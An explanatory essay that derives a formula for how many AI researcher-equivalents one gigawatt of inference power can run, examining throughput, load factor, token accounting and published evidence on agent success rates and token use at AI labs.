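# How Many Automated AI Researchers One Gigawatt of Inference Power Can Run

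## The question and the formula that answers it

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that does the job of a person who develops AI, including choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. OpenAI hopes to have one by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached an earlier stage, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its staff already rely heavily on agents, which are AI systems that work through a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, according to Fortune (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, regardless of what it achieves.

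If AI systems can do research, hiring no longer determines the size of a lab's research staff. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put the combined headcount of the frontier labs at around 10,000, and not all of those people are researchers. It points out that the number of AI chips can double in a year, while the human population cannot. Each running copy of a model needs chips, and the chips need electricity, so the available power limits how many copies a lab can run. Labs already describe their size in terms of power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* cites OpenAI's disclosure that its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025.

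People were making such counts before the systems existed. *Counting AGIs*, an essay from 2024, opens with a forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner of "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents" running on the chips of the day. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, asked whether the chips now on order could supply a country's worth of labor. These counts are hard to compare because they are based on different stocks of chips and different definitions of a worker. Fixing the power at one gigawatt removes the first difference, but the second is harder to resolve.

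### Power, tokens and batches

A gigawatt is a rate of energy use, equal to one billion joules per second. Annual electricity statistics are given in terawatt-hours, which can be converted to average power by dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year. The world's data centers consumed 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 47 gigawatts, according to *Position* (2026), a paper that treats running AI models as producing text from energy. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts would be around 90% of the UK's generating capacity, so one gigawatt would be about 3%. Because power is a rate, a gigawatt supports a certain amount of research per hour for as long as the supply lasts, and a head count of researchers is also a rate of this kind.

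A model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights, and inference uses them to produce an answer to new input. The gigawatt here is for inference alone, so a lab with a gigawatt in total would have less for inference. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI devoted about 44% of its computing stock to inference in late 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model, and the rest to training and experiments. Automated researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and the gigawatt does not include those chips.

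Models read and write text in tokens, which average roughly 0.75 of an English word, according to the newsletter Jam with AI. In the first stage, prefill, the chips process the whole input in parallel and fill the KV cache, a stored record of the text so far. In the second stage, decode, the chips write the output one token at a time, rereading the weights and the KV cache from memory for each token.

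Reading the weights takes time, so operators serve many requests together in a batch. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an openly downloadable model with a trillion parameters, running on an Nvidia rack of 72 chips. The weights fill 500 gigabytes, and at full memory speed the rack needs about 0.87 milliseconds to read them once. Each read yields one token for every request in the batch, so a batch of 800 requests yields 800 tokens. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of its weights, so the arithmetic for each token uses 32 billion active parameters rather than the full trillion.

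Each request in the batch also has its own KV cache, which the chips have to read as well. So a bigger batch raises the rack's total output, but each user's text arrives more slowly. Benchmarks call the speed that one user receives interactivity. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *Interactivity*, a speed of 50 tokens per second means a new token appears about every 20 milliseconds. SemiAnalysis is a chip-research firm that runs InferenceX, a public benchmark of inference hardware. In its measurements of Kimi K2.6 on one such rack, tokens per second per megawatt fall about twelvefold as the number of simultaneous requests drops from roughly 1,203 to 27. A figure for tokens per megawatt is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how fast each copy was running.

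### From megawatts to researchers

The calculation needs five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| P | Facility power: the electricity that the whole data center draws, cooling and losses included | megawatts |
| s | Per-stream speed: output tokens per second that one stream receives | tokens/second per stream |
| T(s) | Throughput per megawatt: output tokens per second, over all streams, from one megawatt of facility power when each stream runs at speed s, for a stated model and context length | tokens/second per megawatt |
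| U | Load factor: the share of maximum token output that the fleet delivers on average | none |
| r | Output tokens an AI needs to do what a human researcher does in one hour | tokens per researcher-hour, divided by 3,600 to give tokens/second per researcher |

A stream is one running copy of a model writing one sequence of tokens. Fully loaded, a site of P megawatts writes P × T(s) tokens per second. Real fleets have quiet hours and half-empty batches, which is what U corrects for. Dividing the result by the speed of one stream gives the number of streams:

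n = P × T(s) × U / s

The units work out. Megawatts cancel against "per megawatt", which leaves tokens per second, and dividing by tokens per second per stream leaves streams.

To get from streams to researchers, divide the same output by the tokens per second that one researcher's worth of work uses up:

N = P × T(s) × U / r = n × s / r

N is the number of researcher-equivalents, where one researcher-equivalent is the running capacity that does as much research work per hour as one human researcher does in a working hour. The speed s appears only inside T(s) in the first form of this equation. The ratio s / r converts n into N, because it is the share of a researcher's hourly work that one stream does in an hour.

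The same relation holds in terms of energy. A megawatt is a million joules per second, so a site that uses 10 joules per output token produces 100,000 tokens per second from each megawatt. The 10 joules cover the whole facility. Engineers usually measure energy at the computing equipment and then multiply by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power to the power that reaches that equipment. For example, 8 joules at the equipment and a PUE of 1.25 make 10 joules for the facility. *Position* gives a production function with this structure (power divided by energy per token, times a utilization factor) and adds a second limit, the arithmetic the chips can perform. The lower of the two limits determines the output. T(s) measured on real hardware at full load already reflects both.

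An example site with round, invented numbers has P = 1,000 megawatts, U = 0.5, and a throughput of 100,000 tokens per second per megawatt when each stream runs at 50 tokens per second. It generates 50 million tokens per second, enough for a million streams. If an hour of a researcher's work takes 360,000 output tokens, or 100 per second, then N is 500,000 and each researcher-equivalent consists of two streams. The table varies the assumptions but keeps the site at one gigawatt.

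| Invented case | s | T(s) | r, tokens per hour | n | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 50 | 100,000 | 360,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Faster streams | 100 | 60,000 | 360,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Research takes ten times the tokens | 50 | 100,000 | 3,600,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Research takes a tenth of the tokens | 50 | 100,000 | 36,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

Changing r by a factor of ten in either direction does not change n. Doubling the stream speed cuts n by 70% but N by only 40%, because each stream does twice the work. The formula assumes that two slow copies are worth one copy running at twice the speed. Whether this is true of research is an open question, and calculating N does not answer it.

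Several published figures are values of n. NVIDIA reports concurrent agents per megawatt at 20 and at 60 tokens per second per agent, which is n divided by P at two values of s. Li and Bye define an agent as one continuously running session, and equate 1.9 billion such sessions, on a cheaper model, with the working hours of 8 billion full-time workers. The multiplier of about 4.2 is the 168 hours in a week divided by a 40-hour working week, and Li and Bye are clear that they are comparing only hours, not how much an agent gets done in an hour. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, gives copies and speed separately, with about a million copies each thinking at 50 times human speed. If r is human thinking speed, N is 50 million.

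### Which tokens count

Both r and T(s) count only output tokens, including the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Input still lowers T(s), because chips that spend time on prefill or on rereading a long KV cache write fewer output tokens. A value of T(s) therefore needs a stated context length. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's latest chips worldwide at the end of 2025 could together write 20 billion output tokens per second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, but 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input per request.

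The choice of convention is arbitrary, but r and T(s) have to use the same one, because agents read far more tokens than they write. Milkweed's *Compute as People* cites a study in which agents used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens per eight-hour run, a ratio of 58 to 1. Taking r from the total of those two numbers and T(s) from a benchmark that reports output would make N too small by a factor of almost 60. Using output tokens for r and total tokens for T(s) would make N too large. This error is just as easy to make, since some benchmark comparisons use total tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt* describes one that ranks systems by total tokens per second per megawatt. Company statistics can mix in input too. Google's figure of 1.2 billion tokens per second very likely includes it, and Epoch AI, assuming eight input tokens for each output token, estimates output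 alone at about 130 million tokens per second.

### How uncertain each factor is

A gigawatt can mean power drawn from the grid or power delivered to the computing equipment. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's gigawatt figures most likely refer to power at the equipment. *Position* gives an industry-average PUE of about 1.56 and values of 1.08 to 1.09 for leading sites, so a gigawatt at the equipment takes about 1.56 gigawatts from the grid at an average site and 1.08 at a very efficient one. A count per gigawatt can therefore shift by about half depending on the definition.

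The load factor is somewhat less certain. *Position* cites an observed range of 0.3 to 0.7. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 assumed a utilization of 5% to 30%, but that percentage applies to the chips' theoretical arithmetic speed, so it already includes the memory delays that a measured T(s) includes. Multiplying a benchmark result by 5% would count those delays twice.

The uncertainty in T(s) depends on how many of the inputs are known. For an open model on a known rack with a fixed context length, calibrating against benchmark runs lowered Epoch AI's estimate from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second per rack. When the context length varies from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the estimates span a fortyfold range. The strongest commercial models add another unknown because their makers do not publish their size. Epoch AI could only estimate that GPT-5 has between 50 billion and 300 billion active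 parameters.

The widest gap is in r, the number of tokens needed per unit of useful work. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it a "less measured variable". Epoch AI estimated it for general work in two ways. Human thinking, at about 380 words per minute, comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 30,000 an hour. The tokens that GPT-5 actually spent on software tasks that take people an hour come to between 800,000 and 8 million a day, or 100,000 to 1 million an hour. With the same chips running the same million streams, the toy site above would support 6 million researcher-equivalents at 30,000 tokens an hour and 180,000 at 1 million. Neither estimate is specific to research, and an hour of AI research may contain a good deal that resembles neither ordinary human thinking nor software tasks.

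## What counts as one researcher-equivalent

Measuring r, the tokens an AI needs to do an hour of a researcher's work, requires a rule for deciding when the AI has done that work. People who count AI workers use at least four such rules, and the same fleet can count as thousands of researcher-equivalents under one and zero under another.

### Four ways to count

Streams, the n in the formula, are the easiest to count. A stream counts as one whether it produces a correct proof or nonsense. Similarly, 1,000 agents running for 24 hours count as 3,000 eight-hour agent-workdays, whatever they produce.

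Task equivalents measure an agent's work by the time a person would need to do it. If a person would need three hours for a task and an agent completes it, the agent has done three researcher-hours of work, however long it ran. A fleet that completes 1,000 researcher-hours of tasks every hour counts as 1,000 researcher-equivalents.

Full replacement is a stricter standard. A fleet meets it only if a lab could give it a researcher's whole job, including choosing which problems to work on, judging whether a result means anything, and changing course when an approach fails.

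Suppose 1,000 agents run continuously for a week on tasks that would each take a person three hours. Each attempt takes an agent one hour, and half the attempts succeed. People pick the tasks and check the results.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Streams | Agents running at once, one stream each | 1,000 |
| Agent-workdays | 1,000 agents × 168 hours / 8 | 21,000 in the week |
| Task equivalents | 1,000 attempts an hour × 3 hours × 0.5 | 1,500 researchers |
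| Full replacement | People still choose and judge | 0 researchers |

The choice of rule determines r in the formula. For task equivalents, r is the total number of output tokens the fleet writes, including those from failed attempts, divided by the researcher-hours of work it completes. For full replacement, r also includes the tokens the fleet uses to choose problems and judge results. If agents cannot do that work with any number of tokens, r is infinite and N is zero. Unless stated otherwise, N counts task equivalents.

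*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) shows that the last two rules can give very different counts. Researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing, and the papers' original authors graded the output. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. They would score well on task equivalents for engineering and zero on full replacement.

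Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, staff credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped generate key insights for training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

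### When to correct for working hours

Because N is a comparison of an hour of running with an hour at work, it leaves out the factor of about 4.2 between a 168-hour week and a 40-hour one. With that factor, the hypothetical one-gigawatt site with N = 500,000 would do the weekly work of 2.1 million full-time researchers. The factor applies when estimating how many employees it would take to match the fleet over a year, but not when comparing the fleet with people who are at work at that moment.

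The correction works only if the load factor U is an average over the whole week. A fleet that runs at full load for 40 hours and is idle for the other 128 has a U of 0.24. Multiplying by 4.2 gives one full-time person for each researcher-equivalent at full load, as it should.

Agent-workdays already include nights and weekends. A copy that runs nonstop produces 21 agent-workdays a week, 4.2 times a person's five, so multiplying a count of agent-workdays by 4.2 would count the extra hours twice.

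### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published two reports on its own research staff in 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. In the September report, "researcher" means any member of the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The usage data cover most but not all of the agents' activity. The October figures in the table come from The Rundown AI and from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

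| Measure | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Average agent running time | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day |
| Median researcher's usage per day, at list prices | over $600 | $2,400 |
| 90th-percentile researcher's usage per day, at list prices | over $7,000 | $23,000 |

The August ratio of 3.1 measures how long agents ran, not how much research they produced, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as "more than three days of research output" for every human day. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, converts the ratio to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. That makes 124 agent-hours per 40-hour working week, so on average about 0.74 agents per researcher were running at any moment in the 168-hour calendar week. The investor Tunguz compares the arrangement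 to paying for a second and third shift with a scrap rate of 50%.

The price of an agent-workday can't be calculated by dividing the median spend of $2,400 by the average running time of 5.7 agent-workdays, which gives about $420. A few very heavy users raise the average without moving the median. Suppose nine researchers each use one agent-workday a day and a tenth researcher uses 40, all at $1,000 per agent-workday. The median spend is $1,000 and the average running time is 4.9 agent-workdays, so the same division gives $204, about a fifth of the true price.

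The published percentiles set a minimum for the average. At least 10% of researchers used $23,000 a day or more, and another 40% used between $2,400 and $23,000. If they all used the minimum for their group and everyone else used nothing, the average would be $3,260 a day. That is about $570 per agent-workday, if the spending and running-time figures cover the same people and days. The true figure is probably a good deal higher. The dollar amounts are based on list prices rather than OpenAI's computing costs, and EconoTimes notes that switching to more expensive models also raises them.

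The success rates in the November report come closer to a task equivalent. OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and counted those that agents finished without human intervention. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success also varied by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models.

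For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent as a classifier to judge success on tasks where it could find a ground-truth outcome, and left out cases where the result was uncertain. If agents did worse in those cases, the published rates are too high. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention, so a success in that report could include human help. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the rates in the two reports are not directly comparable. The human times are also estimates. If the classifier estimates three hours for a task that takes a person two, a count of task equivalents is 50% too high.

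The success rates also depend on which tasks people delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones. If the routine share of delegated work rises from 5% to 43%, the overall rate goes from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign. People may also give better agents harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. In either case, the rates exclude the work researchers keep for themselves, so a 46% success rate on delegated tasks doesn't mean that agents can do 46% of research.

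Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead measures how much of AI research and development AI performs. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February, with tasks weighted by human working time. That is about 0.35 researcher-hours of AI-led work for every researcher-hour of other work. To lead a task, Claude had to complete most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings. That ratio is far below the 3.1 agent-workdays that OpenAI counted in the same month, though the two labs work differently.

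OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means six researchers with agents are worth ten without them, so the agents add about two-thirds of a researcher for each person on the team. This is only a hypothetical survey answer, but it measures how much the agents are worth rather than how long they run.

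### Hard cases

If a copy fails half its tasks, its value depends on how easy the failures are to spot. When they are obvious and a second try is as likely to work as the first, each finished task takes two attempts on average. This doubles r, so the copy counts for half as much as one that always succeeds. A 50% success rate on a six-hour task can still be useful when checking is quick, though *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) calls it "essentially useless". If a person can check an attempt in 20 minutes, checking two attempts takes 40 minutes and saves six hours of work. If checking an attempt takes three hours, it saves nothing. If nobody checks the work, a chain of five tasks that each succeed half the time succeeds as a whole only about 3% of the time. A copy that fails the same half of its tasks on every attempt can do only the other half, and its N for the tasks it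 fails is zero.

An agent can start other agents, called subagents, to handle parts of a task. A subagent that runs for two minutes contributes 1/240 of an agent-workday but counts as a whole worker in a head count. OpenAI's figures for how many agents a researcher runs at once include subagents, so one agent that briefly runs three subagents produces a peak of four. More than two-thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four, according to The Rundown AI. In a count of task equivalents, a subagent's tokens are included in r as part of the total for its task, and the subagent is not added to N.

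A copy that does an hour of human work in six minutes is one stream and produces one agent-workday every eight hours, but it counts as ten researcher-equivalents. In the formula, s / r is 10 if the stream runs at 100 tokens per second and r is 36,000 tokens per hour (10 per second). Running all week, the copy does the work of 42 full-time people. The tenfold speedup applies only to tasks where thinking and writing take up the time, because a four-hour training run takes four hours for the copy too.

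Nobody knows how long a person would need to solve some problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, they worked 880,000 agent-hours. At 2,000 hours a year, one person would take 440 years to work that many hours.

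The number of researchers the fleet equals depends on how long people would have needed to produce the proof. If ten mathematicians would have needed ten years, that is 200,000 researcher-hours, and dividing by 88 hours makes the fleet equal to about 2,300 researchers. If one mathematician who already had the right idea would have needed two years, that is 4,000 researcher-hours, and the same fleet equals about 45 researchers. Both human times are guesses.

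The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the method did come from outside, the agents did less of the research than one would infer from the proof. Also, 10,000 agents may not do 10,000 times the work of one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a test in which teams of agents did worse than their best member, though most of the tests it lists used models from 2024 and 2025.

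### One number for uneven skills

All of these cases assume that a single exchange rate between agents and researchers makes sense. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Models can match experts on many difficult tasks and fail at others that most people find simple, a pattern known as jaggedness. The paper proposes measuring a profile of these strengths and weaknesses. On this view, a statement like "this site equals 500,000 researchers" describes a kind of researcher who doesn't exist, one who is excellent at watching training runs and poor at writing the code that serves a model.

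The count can avoid this objection if it covers one type of task at a time, because each type has its own r and therefore its own N. Suppose the invented site could support 500,000 researcher-equivalents if every attempt succeeded. With OpenAI's success rates, and assuming failed attempts are easy to spot and repeat, it would support 395,000 for monitoring training runs and 125,000 for writing model-serving code.

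These can be combined for a particular job by weighting each r by the share of a researcher's time that goes to that type of task:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + ...

Here w₁ is the share of time spent on the first type of task and r₁ is the number of tokens an hour of that work takes. For a job split evenly between monitoring and serving code, N is 190,000, compared with a simple average of 260,000. The task agents are worse at counts for more because it uses most of the tokens. If the job includes any work that agents cannot do at all, r is infinite and N falls to zero, as in the full-replacement case.

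The weights are the weakest part of this reply. OpenAI expects that as automation progresses, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. An exchange rate based on how researchers spent their time in 2025 would then overstate what the same agents could add later. The individual r values are also hard to estimate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation group METR, finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

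## Tokens per researcher-hour

People estimate r by counting the words in human thought, by measuring how many tokens agents use on tasks that take a person a known time, or by looking at how many tokens people use when they work with agents. The estimates range from a few thousand to several million output tokens per researcher-hour, partly because the methods do not all measure the same thing.

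### Matching human thought

Epoch AI's figure of 30,000 tokens an hour comes from a thinking speed of 380 words per minute, or 22,800 words an hour. At 0.75 words per token, that is 30,400 tokens an hour, or 8.4 a second.

This conversion works only if one human "token" accomplishes as much as one model token, which Epoch AI itself doubts. GPT-5, for example, translates text with far fewer tokens than the conversion gives for a human translator's thinking time.

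The speed of 380 words per minute is also one choice among several. Someone who types 50 words a minute without stopping writes 4,000 tokens an hour, and someone who reads 240 words a minute takes in 19,200. Inner speech is harder to count because people abbreviate it, so a few silent words can stand for a thought that takes a paragraph to write down. Counting only typed text would cut r to about an eighth of Epoch AI's figure, while counting abbreviated thoughts at full length would raise it.

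Another mismatch is that Epoch AI's 30,000 tokens an hour cover everything a worker reads, thinks and writes, but r covers only what the model writes. If a researcher spends a third of the day reading, about 20,000 tokens an hour are left to compare with model output. A researcher studying a plot may not be thinking in words.

### Matching tasks

Measuring how many tokens agents use on real tasks avoids having to estimate how many model tokens equal a human thought. Epoch AI's 2025 range for GPT-5, 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour of human work, comes from METR's software tasks, which have known human completion times. That is 3 to 33 model tokens for every token of human thought.

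The human times in this comparison are probably too long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they come mostly from skilled contractors who, like new hires, had no more background on the task than the agent did. If a researcher who knows the project needs half as long, the same tokens replace half as many researcher-hours, so r doubles.

The value of r also depends on whether METR counts only output tokens or input tokens as well. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. The model's 50% time horizon, the time humans need for tasks it completes half the time, was 2 hours and 42 minutes. Five million tokens over 2.7 human hours is 1.9 million an hour if they are all output. But agents send their whole context back to the model at every step, so most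 of a combined total would be input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) analyzes coding runs with the model Kimi K3 in which output made up only 2.5% to 3.6% of all tokens. At those shares, r for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be 46,000 to 67,000.

Costs in dollars are easier to convert, because output is a much larger share of the bill. It was 50% to 54% in the same Kimi K3 runs. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Epoch AI assumes that an agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes and that 80% of the input is cached. At $5 per million fresh input tokens, $0.50 per million cached and $25 per million output, the cost of writing a million tokens is:

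| Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|
| 5 million fresh input | $25 |
| 20 million cached input | $10 |
| 1 million output | $25 |
| Total | $60 |

Each $60 of spending corresponds to about a million output tokens, so dollar costs can substitute for unpublished token counts.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, gives the cost and running time for much longer tasks. The agent must rebuild a whole program, without seeing its source code, so that it produces the same output as the original. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 working hours. At $60 per million tokens, the run produced about 4.2 million tokens, which puts r between 6,200 and 52,000.

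The running time provides a check on this conversion. Epoch AI found that Opus 4.7 typically writes 40 to 45 tokens per second, so a single stream could write at most about 2.3 million tokens in 14 hours. Either the agent ran several streams at once, or it read more than 25 tokens for each one it wrote. With 2.3 million tokens, r would be 3,300 to 28,000, below the estimate from human thought.

Rebuilding a program suits an agent unusually well because the original program's behavior is an exact specification. The models have also probably seen the original code in training, though Epoch AI found that they rebuilt several programs that passed its screen for memorization and failed to rebuild some that didn't pass. Of the 25 programs, 17 had at least one perfect run (Clark 2026, *Import AI 466*).

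The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to cut the time needed to train a small language model, is closer to AI research. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors and concluded that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then gave agents the same problem and looked for the budget at which humans become more cost-effective. For the best agents, that budget was at most about $3,000.

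At that point, $3,000 of agent work produces the same improvement as $3,000 of human work, which is 20 hours. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, which leaves $300 to $900 for tokens. If a million output tokens again cost $60, the agents wrote 5 to 15 million tokens, and r is 250,000 to 750,000. METR thinks only about 70% of the best models' contributions were good enough to merge. If the break-even budget does not already account for this, r rises to between 360,000 and 1.1 million.

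These figures depend on two interviews and an assumed price, but they come from a research problem and include the tokens agents used on ideas that did not work. They apply only to the strongest models. When METR rechecked the final results of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, it found no improvement over the starting point. Their apparent gains were noise, so r is infinite for both models on this problem.

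### Whether longer tasks take more tokens per hour

The philosopher Ord argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that these costs are rising exponentially. Using a METR chart, Ord estimated that GPT-5 costs about $13 per human-hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. The hourly cost is about nine times as high for a task less than three times as long. If the price per token is the same, the number of tokens per researcher-hour, r, also rises about ninefold.

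But Epoch AI puts the cost of a one-hour task for the same model at $1 to $10. The gap exists partly because METR had to estimate prices for OpenAI's reasoning models from an older model's prices, and Ord suspects the true costs are several times lower. Such an overestimate would shift both of Ord's figures by the same factor, so it cannot explain the rise between them.

Ord's method is a likelier explanation. METR plots performance against a spending limit and counts every unfinished run as a failure. Ord divides that limit by the time horizon reached. A two-hour horizon depends partly on successes at tasks longer than two hours, so the limit has to be high enough for those, and a typical two-hour task costs less than the limit. Ord's figures therefore describe the cost of work at the edge of a model's ability, where r does seem to rise steeply.

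ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) shows a similar pattern within single runs. Its 134 tasks took experts an average of 57.2 hours each, and agents worked on each for 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. If it wrote tokens at a steady rate, points gained after the second hour took about 16 times as many tokens on average as earlier ones. Later points may also take people longer, so r would not necessarily rise by the same factor.

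The benefit of extra tokens also depends on the problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that scores on some benchmarks, including the mathematics test FrontierMath, keep improving well beyond the token budgets evaluators normally allow. Scores on others improve much less. Any value of r should therefore come with the quality of result required.

For tasks that a model can finish comfortably, there is little sign that r rises with task length. Opus 4.7 needed at most 52,000 output tokens per human-hour on a job of several weeks, while GPT-5 needed at least 100,000 on one-hour jobs. This is only weak evidence that r falls with length, because the models and the kind of work differ and the GPT-5 count may include input tokens. An even longer MirrorCode run took 19 days and cost $2,600, according to Epoch AI. At $60 per million, that is 43 million output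 tokens. If a person would have needed three months, or 480 hours, to write the program, r would be about 90,000, provided the run succeeded.

Differences between runs and models can hide the effect of task length on token use. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 software problems, four times each. Total token use rose with the time experts expected a problem to take, but the correlation was weak (Kendall's tau of 0.32, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly). About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Token use could differ by a factor of 30 between runs of the same problem, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5.

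Newer models also get further in the same time. *EdgeBench* found that the progress agents make in two hours on a set of 18 tasks grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Unless newer models also write many more tokens per hour, a 2025 value of r is too high for the models of late 2026.

### What heavy users consume

Records of everyday use cover far more work than any benchmark. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI converts this to about 5 million output tokens at Opus 4.7 prices, or 625,000 an hour over an eight-hour day. Because $300 is a cap, actual use may be much lower. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, including input, or about 24 million per person per day. At 25 input tokens per output token, Epoch AI estimates about 1 million output tokens per person per day,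 or 125,000 per working hour.

The Meta figure depends heavily on the 25-to-1 ratio. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, a study of coding agents at the software company JetBrains, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) found that the median call sends about 400 times as many tokens as it receives. If that held for all of Meta's tokens, output would be about 59,000 a day, or 7,300 an hour. The median call is probably a poor guide to the total, though, because a few calls with long answers can account for much of the output. Across whole coding runs, the shares in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* imply 27 to 39 input tokens per output token. At 39 to 1, the Meta figure is about 73,000 an hour.

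Neither company's figure is a value of r, because the engineers did part of the work. Suppose an engineer uses 125,000 output tokens an hour and gets 50% more done as a result. The agents do the equivalent of half an hour of the engineer's work each hour, so r is 250,000. If the engineer gets only 10% more done, r is 1.25 million.

The JetBrains study offers some evidence on the size of that gain. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 engineers for five weeks and compared each engineer's weeks with one another. A week with twice the token spend had only about 10% more commits (saved changes to the code). At that rate, going from 1 million to 2 million output tokens a day would add a tenth of a day's work, or 0.8 hours, which also makes r 1.25 million.

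This measures the output from the last million tokens, and the first million may well have produced more. It is also an association, since engineers choose how much to use the agents. Commits leave out design and code review, and in nearly nine of ten survey evaluations, technical staff reported using agents for work other than coding, such as research and planning. If the extra tokens went into that work, 1.25 million is too high. Token use was generally a poor guide to output. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, those at the 90th percentile of token use used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those at the 10th.

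OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the top 1% of its daily Codex users regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours a day in June. At 35 tokens per second, roughly the speed at which OpenAI serves GPT-5.5, 60 agent-hours of uninterrupted writing would produce 7.6 million tokens, or 945,000 for each hour of an eight-hour day. The real number is lower because agents also wait for tests and other tools. The median OpenAI researcher's usage in October, $2,400 a day, would be 40 million output tokens at $60 per million, though newer models may cost more per token.

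The same conversion gives a rough figure for the Navier–Stokes proof. If OpenAI's 10,000 agents each wrote 35 tokens per second for all 88 hours, they produced about 110 billion tokens. Dividing by the guess of 200,000 researcher-hours for the human equivalent gives an r of about 550,000, and dividing by the guess of 4,000 hours gives about 28 million.

### Failed attempts and checking

The earlier example of a copy that fails half its tasks, which doubles r, extends to any success rate. Let k be the output tokens in one attempt for each human-hour of the task, and p the share of attempts that succeed. If failures are again easy to spot and retries are as good as first attempts, then

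r = k / p

With OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, r is 2.2 times k, rising to 4 times k with the 25% rate for model-serving code.

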